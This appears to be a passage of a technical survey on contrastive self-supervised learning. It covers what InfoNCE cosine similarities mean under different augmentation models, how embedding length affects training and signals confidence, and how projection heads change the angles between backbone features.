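The von Mises-Fisher distribution treats all directions alike, so it assumes that augmentations disturb every factor equally. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025), in *InfoNCE*, object that real augmentations do nothing of the kind. A crop may remove most of an image, a blur makes moderate changes to sharpness, and colour distortion leaves edges almost untouched. They replace the single concentration with one for each factor:

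$$p(s'\mid s)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\,(s'_i-s_i)^2\Big)$$

A large $\lambda_i$ means that augmentations barely change factor $i$. If every $\lambda_i$ equals $\lambda$, the distribution is again von Mises-Fisher, with $\kappa=2\lambda$, because the squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine.

Suppose shape has $\lambda=25$ and colour has $\lambda=5$. A difference of 0.4 in shape multiplies the likelihood of a positive pair by 0.02, while the same difference in colour multiplies it by 0.45. Either difference lowers the cosine between the factors by 0.08, so an encoder that preserved the factors' cosines could not match both likelihoods at any temperature and would not minimise InfoNCE.

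Rusak and colleagues' remedy, the AnInfoNCE loss, uses a squared distance with a learned weight for each coordinate. They proved that minimising this loss recovers the factors up to rotations and reflections among factors that share the same concentration $\lambda$. In simulations with ten factors, they fixed $\lambda$ at 5 for five factors and varied it for the rest. AnInfoNCE recovered both groups over a wide range of values, whereas with ordinary InfoNCE the $R^2$ for the more disturbed group was about 0. With a generator trained on handwritten digits and ten different concentrations between 5 and 50, AnInfoNCE scored 99.7% and InfoNCE 77.4%. InfoNCE's failure to recover the more disturbed factors agrees with Torralba and Weiss's finding that the optimum can leave some directions empty.

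The true factors are unknown for real photographs, so Rusak and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier could predict from the features how an augmentation had changed a view, for example in brightness or hue. Chance accuracy was 50%.

| Dataset and loss | Class accuracy | Augmentation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, InfoNCE | 90.9% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10, AnInfoNCE | 88.4% | 80.5% |
| ImageNet, InfoNCE | 68.2% | 74.4% |
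| ImageNet, AnInfoNCE | 59.0% | 79.3% |

Features learned with AnInfoNCE kept more information about the disturbed factors but were worse for recognising objects. Discarding information can evidently help classification, so a high linear-probe score does not show that a network has recovered the hidden factors.

Rusak and colleagues trace the trade-off mainly to the augmentations. On handwritten digits, the factors of augmented views did not follow their model's bell-shaped distribution, and some had two peaks. On rendered scenes, the trade-off disappeared when they used only one type of augmentation, or changed the factors directly instead of augmenting the images. Their model is more realistic than the von Mises-Fisher one, but it does not describe SimCLR's combination of augmentations.

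### An example with scrambled colour

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of red cubes, blue cubes, red balls and blue balls. The augmentation keeps the shape and picks the colour at random, so a view of a red cube is as likely to be blue as red. The table gives the InfoNCE loss for four arrangements of the embeddings at temperature 0.5, with the logarithm of the number of negatives subtracted and that number taken to infinity.

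| Arrangement of the four objects | Cosine of red cube and blue cube | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| cubes at one point, balls at the opposite point | 1 | −0.68 |
| a square, with shape on one axis and colour on the other | 0 | −0.13 |
| everything at one point | 1 | 0 |
| a regular tetrahedron | −0.33 | 0.14 |

The square represents both factors faithfully, but its loss is much higher than that of the arrangement that merges the colours. The tetrahedron, which separates all four objects equally, has a higher loss than even total collapse, because half of the positive pairs join a red object to a blue one. Merging the colours gives the lowest possible loss at every temperature, because it aligns all the positive pairs perfectly and puts the two shapes as far apart as possible.

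A red cube and a blue cube therefore get a cosine of 1 despite their different colours. The cosine measures how interchangeable two inputs are under the training augmentations, not how much they resemble each other overall. Two inputs are interchangeable to the extent that one could readily take the other's place in a positive pair. If the augmentation scrambled shape and kept colour, the four objects would instead pair by colour, the red cube with the red ball.

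### From interchangeability to a number

*Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (2021) uses a loss that makes this reading exact. It compares embeddings by their raw dot product, without normalising them:

$$L=-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)\cdot f(x^-))^2\big]$$

Here $x^+$ is another view of the same image and $x^-$ a random view. Let $w_{xx'}$ be the probability that $x$ and $x'$ form a positive pair, and $w_x$ and $w_{x'}$ the probabilities of each view on its own. If their dot product is $d$, the pair contributes $-2w_{xx'}d+w_xw_{x'}d^2$ to the loss. This is a parabola in $d$, with its lowest point at

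$$d=\frac{w_{xx'}}{w_x\,w_{x'}}$$

The best dot product for two views is thus the probability that they occur together divided by the probability that they would do so by chance. In the example with scrambled colour, a given pair of views with the same shape has probability 1/8, compared with 1/16 by chance, so the dot product is 2. For different shapes it is 0.

The ratio also reflects partial scrambling of colour. If each view keeps its object's original colour 90% of the time, the ratio is 3.28 for two views with the same shape and colour, 0.72 for the same shape in different colours, and still 0 for different shapes. The cosine between a red cube and a blue cube is then 0.72/3.28, or 0.22. Stronger colour distortion would raise this cosine without changing the objects.

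With this loss, the length of an embedding also has a meaning. If the augmentation again scrambles colour fully, but only a tenth of the images show balls and the rest show cubes, two views of balls have a ratio of 10 and two views of cubes have a ratio of 1.11. Ball embeddings are therefore about three times as long as cube embeddings. The cosine is 1 within each group, so normalising would remove the information about which shape is rare.

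InfoNCE is lowest when its scores match the logarithm of the same ratio, as Rusak and colleagues use in their proof. Up to a constant for each anchor, the target is

$$\frac{\cos(z,z')}{\tau}=\log\frac{w_{xx'}}{w_x\,w_{x'}}$$

For a given anchor, a candidate whose cosine is 0.2 higher therefore has a ratio about 1.5 times as large at temperature 0.5 and about 7.4 times as large at temperature 0.1. These figures assume that the embeddings can reach the target. They often cannot, because a ratio of 0 would require an infinitely negative score, and cosines stop at −1.

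*Understanding InfoNCE* (Cheng, Wang and Zhang, 2025) derives a similar target from the gradient. If the ratio for a pair is $r$ and there are $n$ candidates, the predicted softmax probability for the pair is $r/(r+n-1)$. In a synthetic test with three features, the predicted probabilities ranged from 0.00087 to 0.00122, with an average error of at most 0.00003. The derivation assumes that each pair's similarity can change independently, which is much safer to assume for three features than for a million photographs.

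### Images that never share a view

Photographs of two different dogs will almost never produce the same view, and neither will photographs of a dog and a lorry. The direct ratio is close to 0 for both pairs, so it cannot explain why a trained network places the two dogs closer together than the dog and the lorry.

Part of the explanation is that views can be linked indirectly. A close-up of brown fur from one photograph may resemble a close-up from a second photograph, which also provides a view of a whole dog. The spectral loss treats views as points in a graph, with stronger links between views that form positive pairs more often. An embedding with far fewer dimensions than there are views cannot reproduce every ratio, and the best approximation keeps the graph's large-scale groups. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved an equivalence between InfoNCE and spectral clustering, a standard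 method for finding such groups, in *Contrastive Learning is Spectral Clustering on Similarity Graph*.

*The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) shows that the network's architecture also matters for factors that augmentations never change. For hidden factors to be recoverable up to rotation, the paper requires that a positive pair can in principle connect any anchor to any region of the factor space that contains data. The von Mises-Fisher distribution meets this condition, but an augmentation that always preserves shape does not, because no positive pair can join a cube to a ball.

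When the condition fails, they prove that some distorted arrangement has a lower loss than every rotation of the true factors. Their construction shrinks the factors that vary and then normalises the result. For example, if only the first factor stays fixed, two views might have factors (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.36. Halving the last two factors raises the cosine to 0.69. A slight shrinkage improves alignment much more than it reduces uniformity, so the loss falls.

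The simulations showed severe distortion when the first of three factors on an ordinary sphere was kept fixed within each positive pair. $R^2$ fell from about 1.00 to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the five generators, and to 0.72 for the fifth. One of the four passed the factors to the encoder unchanged, and $R^2$ was still only 0.06. An encoder that discarded the two varying factors but represented the fixed one linearly would have scored about 0.33. In those four cases, even the factor that the augmentation preserved was therefore distorted, and equal angles did not correspond to equal differences in it.

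With the same loss and the same positive pairs, encoders whose structure mirrored the inverse of the generator restored $R^2$ to between 0.88 and 1.00. Changing the loss so that negatives shared the fixed factor helped less, with scores of 0.60 to 0.65. So two networks trained on identical pairs can place the same images at different angles, and the augmentations alone do not determine what a cosine between two different images means. On CIFAR-10, where the true factors are unknown, Zaliaduonis and colleagues found that a convolutional network's lead in accuracy over a plain network grew when they removed cropping from the augmentations. This is consistent with architecture mattering more when positive pairs carry less information, but accuracy does not measure angles.

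### Similarity search on new images

People often use cosine to find the nearest match to a query among images the network has never seen. *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (Whiteley, 2026) analyses this use without assuming hidden factors or a generator. It replaces the usual search, which returns the candidate with the highest cosine, with one that samples a candidate from the softmax over cosines. It compares this with an ideal search, which weights each candidate by how much more likely it is as a positive partner of the query than as a random draw from the data. This weight is the same ratio that appears in the spectral loss.

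As the number of negatives $k$ grows, InfoNCE approaches the average cross-entropy between the ideal search and the cosine search, with an error proportional to $1/k$. Lowering the loss therefore pushes the cosine search towards ranking by interchangeability. Whiteley also shows that, for a broad class of encoders, adding negatives does not weaken the guarantee that good performance on training data carries over to new data.

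The guarantees become weak under realistic conditions. The guarantee for the limit of unlimited candidates is tight at temperature 0.5 with 8,190 negatives, where the error is at most 0.05. But its bound contains the factor $e^{2/\tau}$, so at temperature 0.1 it allows errors far larger than the loss. The guarantee for a finite set of candidates depends on the average squared ratio. If no two of a million images shared a view, that average would be at least a million, and the permitted error at temperature 0.5 would be in the hundreds or more. The theory is therefore informative only when the views of different images overlap substantially.

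The bounded range of cosines also limits how selective the search for a query's partner can be. At temperature 0.5, the search can favour a candidate over a random draw by a factor of at most 55, so no arrangement of embeddings can match augmentations that make a candidate a thousand times more likely than chance to be the partner.

### Which vectors and methods the results cover

In SimCLR, all of these theorems apply to the projection head's output $z$, not to the backbone feature $h$. Rusak and colleagues note this and therefore left out the projection head in their experiments with generated digits. In their ImageNet experiments with InfoNCE, a linear classifier was 98.7% accurate at telling whether a view had been turned grey when it used $h$, but only 58.6% accurate when it used $z$. In such a network, two views that differ only in colour may have almost the same $z$ but distinguishable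 $h$, and none of these theorems gives the angle between their backbone features.

None of the results covers SimSiam. They all compare how often two views occur together with how often they would by chance, and chance enters the loss through the negatives, which SimSiam lacks. Only part of the colour example carries over. A view of a red cube has partners of both colours, and its prediction $p$ can point in the same direction as all their embeddings only if those embeddings share a direction. A SimSiam network that reached the minimum loss of −1 would therefore also give red and blue cubes a cosine of 1 in $z$. At that minimum, two views with different directions must come from different images. But a cube and a ball can also have a cosine of 1, so two views with the same direction may have nothing in common.

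## What trained networks show: vector length still carries information

The theorems about InfoNCE describe only the directions of embeddings, because the loss doesn't depend on their length. But the length of the vectors a network outputs still affects how fast it trains, and it differs systematically between images.

### Why a step on the cosine lengthens the vector

Take an embedding $z$ and a fixed vector $t$ of length 1, with an angle $\varphi$ between them. Their cosine is $z\cdot t/\|z\|$, and the quotient rule gives its gradient:

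$$\nabla_z\cos(z,t)=\frac{1}{\|z\|}\Big(t-\cos\varphi\,\frac{z}{\|z\|}\Big)$$

The subtracted term is the part of $t$ that points along $z$. What remains is perpendicular to $z$ and has length $\sin\varphi$, so the size of the gradient is $\sin\varphi/\|z\|$. The gradient has no component along $z$ because moving $z$ in that direction changes only its length, not the cosine. The gradient is divided by $\|z\|$ because a sideways step of a given size turns a long vector through a smaller angle than a short one.

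InfoNCE depends on the embeddings only through their cosines. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to an embedding $z$ is a weighted sum of the gradients of those cosines. Each of these is perpendicular to $z$ and inversely proportional in size to the length of $z$, so the gradient of the loss is too.

A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\gamma$ moves $z$ sideways by $\gamma\sin\varphi/\|z\|$. The old vector and the step are the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, so by Pythagoras

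$$\|z'\|^2=\|z\|^2+\frac{\gamma^2\sin^2\varphi}{\|z\|^2}$$

A direct step can therefore lengthen the embedding but never shorten it, a result that Draganov and colleagues trace back to *NormFace*.

Longer vectors in turn slow training down, for two reasons: the gradient is smaller, and the same movement changes the angle less. With an angle of 60 degrees and a learning rate of 0.1, one step has these effects:

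| Length of $z$ | Size of gradient | Sideways step | Change in cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.087 | 0.073 |
| 10 | 0.087 | 0.0087 | 0.00075 |

At length 10 the gradient is 10 times smaller than at length 1, and a gradient step improves the cosine by about 100 times less. If both vectors of a pair have length $\rho$ and both move, a step with learning rate $\gamma$ raises the cosine by less than $2\gamma\sin^2\varphi/\rho^2$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between them, for angles up to 90 degrees.

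The factor $\sin\varphi$ also slows training when two views point in nearly opposite directions, but much less than large vector lengths do. Draganov, Vadgama and Bekkers (2024), in *The Hidden Pitfalls of the Cosine Similarity Loss*, applied these gradients to random pairs of points until the average cosine passed 0.999. Large lengths made this take about 100 times as many steps, and large angles about twice as many. Large angles also become rare early in real training. After one pass through the data, 2% to 28% of positive pairs were more than 90 degrees apart, depending on the method and dataset. By the sixteenth pass, at most 1% were.

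### Why lengths can still shrink in a network

All images share a network's weights, so a training step on one image can also move the embeddings of others. The Pythagoras argument leaves out this effect because it treats each embedding as free to move on its own. Suppose a one-layer network multiplies its input by a matrix. Inputs $a$ and $b$ have length 1 and a dot product of 0.8, and their embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the target for $a$ is (0.6, −0.8), one step at learning rate 0.1 moves its embedding to (1, −0.08), which is slightly longer. The same matrix change moves $b$'s embedding to (0, 0.936), which is 6% shorter. Draganov and colleagues saw SimSiam's embeddings shrink even without any penalty on large weights, and they attribute this to the shared weights.

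Most training setups also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step and so tends to shorten the embeddings. In their 2024 paper, Draganov and colleagues varied its strength on CIFAR-10 and recorded the average length and the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier:

| Weight decay | SimCLR length | SimCLR accuracy | SimSiam length | SimSiam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
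| 0 | 16.4 | 75.3% | 31.4 | 47.9% |
| 0.000005 | 13.5 | 75.7% | 24.5 | 48.2% |
| 0.0005 | 0.41 | 81.3% | 0.81 | 73.3% |
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 54.0% | 0.47 | 57.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.0 | 10.0% | 0.0 | 10.0% |

Moderate weight decay shortened the embeddings and raised accuracy, especially for SimSiam. Too much weight decay shrank the embeddings to zero, and accuracy fell to chance. But weight decay affects the whole network, so this table alone cannot show that shorter embeddings caused the improvement.

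### Starting short, and rescaling the gradient

Weight decay takes time to shorten the embeddings, so Draganov and colleagues used cut-initialisation, which makes them short from the start by dividing all of a network's initial weights by a constant (3 for SimCLR and 9 for SimSiam). Their other method, GradScale, leaves the embeddings unchanged and multiplies each embedding's gradient by the embedding's length, which cancels the division by $\|z\|$ in the formula. The table gives nearest-neighbour accuracy in percent after 500 passes through the data.

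| Training images | SimCLR | SimCLR, cut | SimCLR, GradScale | SimSiam | SimSiam, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.2 | 87.0 | 86.5 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.9 | 52.6 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 61.5 |
| ImageNet100 | 59.4 | 60.9 | did not converge | 62.0 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10, imbalanced | 56.5 | 61.1 | 61.3 | 47.0 | 61.7 |
| CIFAR-100, imbalanced | 24.3 | 26.3 | 29.1 | 21.6 | 31.5 |
| Flowers, imbalanced | 42.6 | 61.6 | 47.2 | 22.5 | 39.9 |

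Most of the gains from cut-initialisation are small on balanced data, with the exception of SimSiam's 5.2 points on ImageNet100. The gains are often large when the data is imbalanced. For example, SimSiam's accuracy rose by 14.7 points on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class has 5,000 images and the rarest about 130.

Much of the benefit of cut-initialisation is faster training. In the 2024 experiments with BYOL on ImageNet100, it raised accuracy from 26.0% to 54.2% after 100 passes, but only from 67.7% to 68.6% after 500. The benefit also depends on batch size. After 100 passes, SimSiam's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 44.3% with batches of 1,024, but fell from 46.1% to 43.1% with batches of 256. Larger batches mean fewer steps per pass, so slow progress at each step probably matters more.

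Cut-initialisation raised the accuracy of two versions of MoCo, another contrastive method, by 4 to 5 points, but lowered the accuracy of DINO, a self-supervised method whose loss does not use cosine similarity, from 43.7% to 29.0%. Smaller initial weights therefore do not help every self-supervised method, which supports the explanation from the cosine gradient. However, cut-initialisation shrinks the weights of every layer, and smaller weights also receive larger gradients where batch normalisation follows a layer. Some of the gain may come from this effect in earlier layers rather than from shorter embeddings.

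GradScale is a cleaner test because it changes only the gradient at the embedding. It improved SimCLR on all five datasets where training converged, but it needed a sixth of the usual learning rate and a warm-up of 100 passes instead of 10. Training did not converge on ImageNet100 or with methods that have no negatives, such as SimSiam.

Draganov and colleagues also proved that the rescaled gradient is not the gradient of any loss function. Rotating a vector from the direction of $t$ to the opposite direction lowers the cosine by 2, whatever the vector's length, but the rescaled gradient added up along the way totals 2 at length 1 and 4 at length 2. Lengthening the vector along its own direction adds nothing, so two routes between the same two points give different totals, which cannot happen with the gradient of a function. This is not necessarily why training failed, since SimSiam's stop-gradient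 has the same property and works.

### Familiar images have longer embeddings

If each update tends to lengthen an embedding, images that resemble many others should end up with longer embeddings, because updates for similar images also move their embeddings. Draganov and colleagues tested this in a simulation. They drew 1,000 points around each of four centres on a sphere, multiplied them by a random matrix, and trained a small network on the results with a version of InfoNCE that takes its positive pairs from the same class. Embeddings with close neighbours tended to be long, and none of those in the densest regions were short. When they made one class appear about half the time, the next about a quarter, and so on, the common classes ended up with longer embeddings than the rare ones. They attribute the large gains on imbalanced data to this difference in length. Classes whose embeddings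 differ in length also receive gradients of different sizes, which they think destabilises training.

The pattern also appeared in SimCLR and SimSiam networks trained on photographs. After 512 passes through CIFAR-10, the networks gave new images from that dataset slightly shorter embeddings than the training images, and gave images from CIFAR-100 much shorter ones. The result was the same with the two datasets swapped.

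Length also predicted accuracy. Draganov and colleagues sorted embeddings from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet100 into bins by length, and found that the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier rose steadily from the shortest bin to the longest. The classifier found neighbours by cosine similarity, which ignores length, so length gave additional information about how likely the classifier was to be right.

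In a public dataset that records about 50 people's labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, people also agreed more on images with longer embeddings. In a second dataset, where several people labelled each training image, their consensus was more often correct for images with longer embeddings. Within each CIFAR-10 class, the images with the longest SimCLR embeddings were typical examples, and those with the shortest were hard to identify.

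Draganov and colleagues measured the lengths of the projection head's output $z$ in SimCLR and the predictor's output $p$ in SimSiam, where the loss applies. Their derivation holds only for those vectors. The lengths of the backbone features $h$ might follow the same pattern, but these experiments do not test that.

### Independent tests of length as a confidence signal

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) had already found length useful for novelty detection in *CSI*. They trained networks on images of a single class, then tried to tell new images of that class from images of other classes. They scored each image by its highest cosine with any training image, by the length of its projected embedding, or by the product of the two. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random new image of the training class scores higher than a random image of another class. Guessing gives 50%.

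| Training images | Cosine only | Length only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 92.7% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.6% | 87.7% | 88.8% |
| ImageNet-30 | 83.2% | 88.6% | 89.3% |

Vector length alone beat cosine similarity alone on all three datasets. These networks were trained with a modified SimCLR loss that treats rotated copies of an image as negatives. But Tack and colleagues found that length also separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 in an ordinary SimCLR network, and that the separation improved as training went on.

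They suggest a different reason for the growth in vector length. Suppose two views have the embeddings (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), with a cosine of 0.6. Raising the shared first number to 3 lengthens both vectors and raises the cosine to 0.95, without reducing the difference between them. This may be easier for a network to learn than removing the difference, and it would learn to do so mainly for the kinds of images it trains on. Neither this explanation nor the one based on repeated updates has been proved for real networks.

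Embedding length can show that a dataset is unfamiliar without showing which of its images the network handles badly. In *URL*, Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) started from a pretrained network, trained it on ImageNet with InfoNCE, and used the length of its embeddings as a measure of certainty. Length separated ImageNet photographs from photographs of birds, cars and shop products with an average AUROC of 0.73. But within a single new dataset, it failed to show which images would have a nearest neighbour of the wrong class. The other methods also did poorly on this harder task, and the best of the eleven compared reached only 0.57, where 0.5 is chance.

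In CLIP, length is also weakly related to how good a photograph looks. Liao, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the length of CLIP's image embeddings with human ratings of image quality in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*. The rank correlation was 0.30, 0.19 and 0.35 on three datasets, and images of similar quality but different content could differ a lot in length. Their improved score reached correlations of 0.45, 0.42 and 0.56, but it barely depends on length. It first divides the embedding's numbers by their standard deviation, so doubling the embedding leaves the score essentially unchanged.

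LeJEPA trains encoders without cosine, and its target, a standard Gaussian distribution, would make length independent of direction. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that trained LeJEPA encoders do not reach this target, and that images far from the average direction of their class have shorter embeddings. They derive this from the loss, which penalises squared distances between views. If all views of an image have length $\rho$ and their directions vary by an amount $D$, the image adds $\rho^2D$ to the loss. Suppose one image has $D=0.1$ and another has $D=0.5$, and one must have length 10 and the other length 20. Giving the longer length to the first image adds 40 + 50 = 90 to the loss, while the reverse adds 10 + 200 = 210. Ambiguous images, whose views vary most in direction, should therefore get the shorter embeddings.

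Das and Chaudhari also trained an encoder with PolarReg, their variant of LeJEPA, which sets separate targets for lengths and directions. A linear probe correctly classified 76.7% of all ImageNet images and 91.8% of the tenth with the longest embeddings. Length separated ImageNet from galaxies, chest X-rays and retina scans with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.95. Length did not reveal mild blur or changes in contrast, because the augmentations had trained the encoder to ignore them.

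This is good evidence that length can indicate confidence, but it does not confirm the explanation based on the cosine gradient. Length directly affects how much LeJEPA's loss penalizes a disagreement between views, but it has no such effect in SimCLR's loss, so the similar pattern in SimCLR must arise in another way.

### What a comparison by cosine discards

Two clear, typical photographs can have a cosine of 0.9, and so can two blurred photographs of something rare in the training data, but the lengths of the embeddings may show that the second result is less reliable. Short embeddings also have less stable angles than long ones if a small change to the image moves both about equally far. Moving an embedding sideways by 0.5 turns it by 27 degrees if its length is 1, but by only 3 degrees if its length is 10.

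Replacing the cosine with a dot product does not solve this, because the dot product combines direction and length in one number. That is useful in novelty detection, where a long embedding is itself a sign that the input is familiar. In text retrieval, Feng and Watanabe found that keeping length improved rankings for some models and ruined them for others. To check whether two particular images match, one can still measure their similarity with the cosine and report the two lengths beside it.

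## What trained networks show: the features people use are not the ones the loss compares

People still usually discard the projection head after training and keep the backbone feature $h$ rather than the projected embedding $z$. *Radial Basis Function Networks as Projection Heads in Self-Supervised Learning* (Schliebitz, Tapken and Atzmueller, 2026) describes this convention as common to SimCLR, SimSiam and three other methods, and calls it wasteful. There are good reasons to discard the head, but they also weaken the link between the loss and the cosine similarity of two backbone features.

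### Why people discard the projection head

When Chen and colleagues introduced SimCLR, they found that a linear probe scored over 10 percentage points higher on $h$ than on $z$. They suggested that training makes $z$ insensitive to the augmentations, so the head can remove information that later tasks need, such as an object's colour or orientation. To test this, they trained small networks to tell from $h$ or from $z$ how an image had been altered. For the last three rows of the table, they had added the alteration to the augmentations used to train SimCLR.

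| What to predict | Chance | From $h$ | From $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| which of four rotations | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| original or noisy | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| original or edge-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

Rotation is undetectable in $z$, and little trace of noise or edge filtering remains, but most colour information does. But Rusak and colleagues' linear classifier was not much better than chance at detecting greyscale views from $z$. The head may therefore keep colour information in a form that only a nonlinear network can extract.

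The head also improves $h$ itself. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR with different heads for 100 passes through ImageNet and ran a linear probe on the backbone feature each time:

| Head used in training | Linear probe on $h$ |
|---|---|
| none | 51.5% |
| orthogonal matrix | 52.2% |
| unrestricted matrix | 61.1% |
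| two-layer nonlinear network | 66.5% |

An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects vectors, so the cosine between two projected embeddings equals the cosine between their backbone features. In the first two rows, the loss therefore compares backbone features by cosine, and accuracy is 9 to 15 points lower than with heads that can change angles. People prefer to use networks with heads that can change angles, where training with cosine does not directly shape the angles in $h$.

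Jing and colleagues also tested DirectCLR, which has no head and applies the cosine loss to only the first few coordinates of $h$. It reached 62.7%. The remaining coordinates still carry useful information because the backbone's last block adds its input to its output, and that input receives gradients in every coordinate.

How much accuracy is lost by using $z$ instead of $h$ depends on the task. In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) put a three-layer head on a ResNet-50 and ran linear probes at every layer. For self-supervised methods, the probe on $h$ beat the probe on the head's output by up to 30 points on ImageNet. But with SimCLR, the first layer of the head did better than $h$ on satellite photographs, rendered scenes of simple shapes, and ImageNet with only 1% of the labels.

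They traced the gap to the choice of positive pairs. When they trained SimCLR with two images of the same class as a positive pair, a probe on $z$ did much better than a probe on $h$ at ImageNet classification. Pairing each image with its nearest neighbour under another pretrained model, which needs no labels, also narrowed the gap on several tasks. The last layer discards whatever varies within a positive pair, so it does worse when the pairs come from ordinary augmentations, which vary some things that matter for classification.

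Bordes and colleagues illustrated the loss of information with a generative model that produces images from a network's features. The model produced golden retrievers when given $h$ for a golden retriever, but dogs of various breeds when given $z$ from the same network. This suggests that two dogs of different breeds can have nearly the same $z$ even when their backbone features differ.

### How far the head changes angles

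If the head is a single matrix $W$, the dot product inside the loss is

$$z\cdot z'=h^\top W^\top W\,h'$$

The product $W^\top W$ determines how much each direction of $h$ counts. All directions count equally, as they do in an ordinary cosine, only if this product is a multiple of the identity matrix. Chen and colleagues trained such a head with a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix and found that the matrix had relatively few large eigenvalues. Two backbone features can therefore differ considerably in most directions with little effect on the loss.

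Jing and colleagues found that $z$ and $h$ also differ in how many dimensions they use. They computed the covariance matrix of SimCLR's embeddings on ImageNet's validation images. Its singular values measure the variance along each independent direction, and for the 128-dimensional $z$ a number of them were about zero. This is called dimensional collapse, which means that the embeddings differ from one another but occupy only part of the available space. The 2,048-dimensional $h$ collapsed in this way only when SimCLR was trained without a head.

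Dimensional collapse makes the embeddings of unrelated images less reliably perpendicular. If the embeddings were spread evenly over only 64 of the 128 dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosines between random pairs would rise from 0.088 to 0.125. Although $h$ does not collapse, its variance can still differ across directions, and a few high-variance directions can dominate the cosine.

For simplified linear networks, Jing and colleagues proved that collapse has two causes. A direction shrinks if augmentation causes more variation along it than there is between images. Collapse can also occur under weak augmentation if the network has two or more layers. When two layers have the same strength $\sigma$ in some direction, both strengths grow at a rate proportional to $\sigma^3$, so a direction that starts with a tenth of another's strength grows at a thousandth of the rate and stays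 far behind. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that this theory does not fully explain why a nonlinear head protects $h$ from collapse.

*The Geometry of Projection Heads* directly measures angles on both sides of the head. It takes published networks, gradually rotates, recolours or blurs an image, and averages the cosine between the altered copies and the original. The table shows the average cosine after the head minus the average in $h$. Barlow Twins, like VICReg, trains embeddings to have uncorrelated coordinates.

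| Network | Rotation | Hue | Saturation | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, vision transformer | +0.34 | +0.23 | +0.32 | +0.04 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | +0.41 | +0.25 | +0.31 | +0.11 |
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | −0.37 | −0.40 | −0.37 | −0.04 |
| Barlow Twins, ResNet-50 | −0.36 | −0.39 | −0.33 | −0.05 |

DINO's head brings altered copies closer together in angle, while the other two heads move them apart. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so the gain of 0.41 means that an image and its rotated copies had an average cosine of at most 0.59 in the backbone of DINO's ResNet-50. These changes are large, given that people often treat a difference of 0.1 as meaningful. However, none of the four networks is SimCLR or SimSiam, and none was trained with a cosine loss.

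*The Geometry of Projection Heads* reports distances from a small ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10. The projection head reduced the average distance between rotated copies of an image by a factor of 4.8, and the distance between class averages by a slightly smaller factor of 3.9. The ratio of class distance to rotation distance rose from 2.04 to 2.50, but that rise is uncertain because the standard deviations over 15 images were 0.52 and 0.72.

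Deeper heads widen the gap between the two layers. In the same paper's SimCLR experiments, a probe scored 4 points lower after the head than before it when the head had one layer, 17 points lower with two, and 24 with three. The probe on $h$ improved from 68.1% to 75.2% as the head deepened. A deeper head therefore gives better backbone features, and probably also ties the angles between them less closely to the loss.

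### The same two objects at different layers

Cosine similarity can also reflect different relationships at different layers. Random crops of one photograph often show different things, such as a mug and the food beside it. In *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026) label the crops with a classifier and estimate that this happens in about 15% of positive pairs on ImageNet. The loss then pulls together the embeddings of objects that merely appear in the same scenes.

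To look for this effect, they cut single objects out of photographs, removed the backgrounds, and averaged each layer's features over every category. They computed the cosine between each pair of categories and compared the ranking with how often the two appear together in real scenes. They also compared it with people's judgements of which objects are most alike. The agreement is a rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. A separate test measured how often an object's features were closest to those of another object in its own category. The results for BYOL were:

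| Layer | Own category closest | Agreement with co-occurrence | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| backbone feature $h$ | 89.9% | 0.035 | 0.183 |
| hidden layer of the head | 83.1% | 0.223 | 0.227 |
| head's output $z$ | 71.7% | −0.049 | 0.080 |

The backbone was best at recognising another object of the same category, and the hidden layer was best at representing which categories belong together. The output, where the loss applies, was worst at all three. SimCLR with a two-layer head showed the same pattern for co-occurrence, with correlations of 0.063 in $h$, 0.142 in the hidden layer and −0.006 in $z$.

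A fork and a plate may therefore have a low cosine similarity in $h$ and a higher one in the head's hidden layer, and neither value is wrong. $h$ is better for finding more forks, but the hidden layer may be better for judging how related two kinds of object are, although even the best correlations with human judgement were modest.

### Why unrelated images can score well above zero

In $z$, an even spread gives two unrelated images a cosine near 0. The backbone feature $h$ of a ResNet has a different geometry. The network's last block ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the network then averages each channel over all positions in the image. Every coordinate of $h$ is therefore zero or positive. The dot product of two such vectors cannot be negative, so their cosine lies between 0 and 1 and the angle between them is at most 90 degrees.

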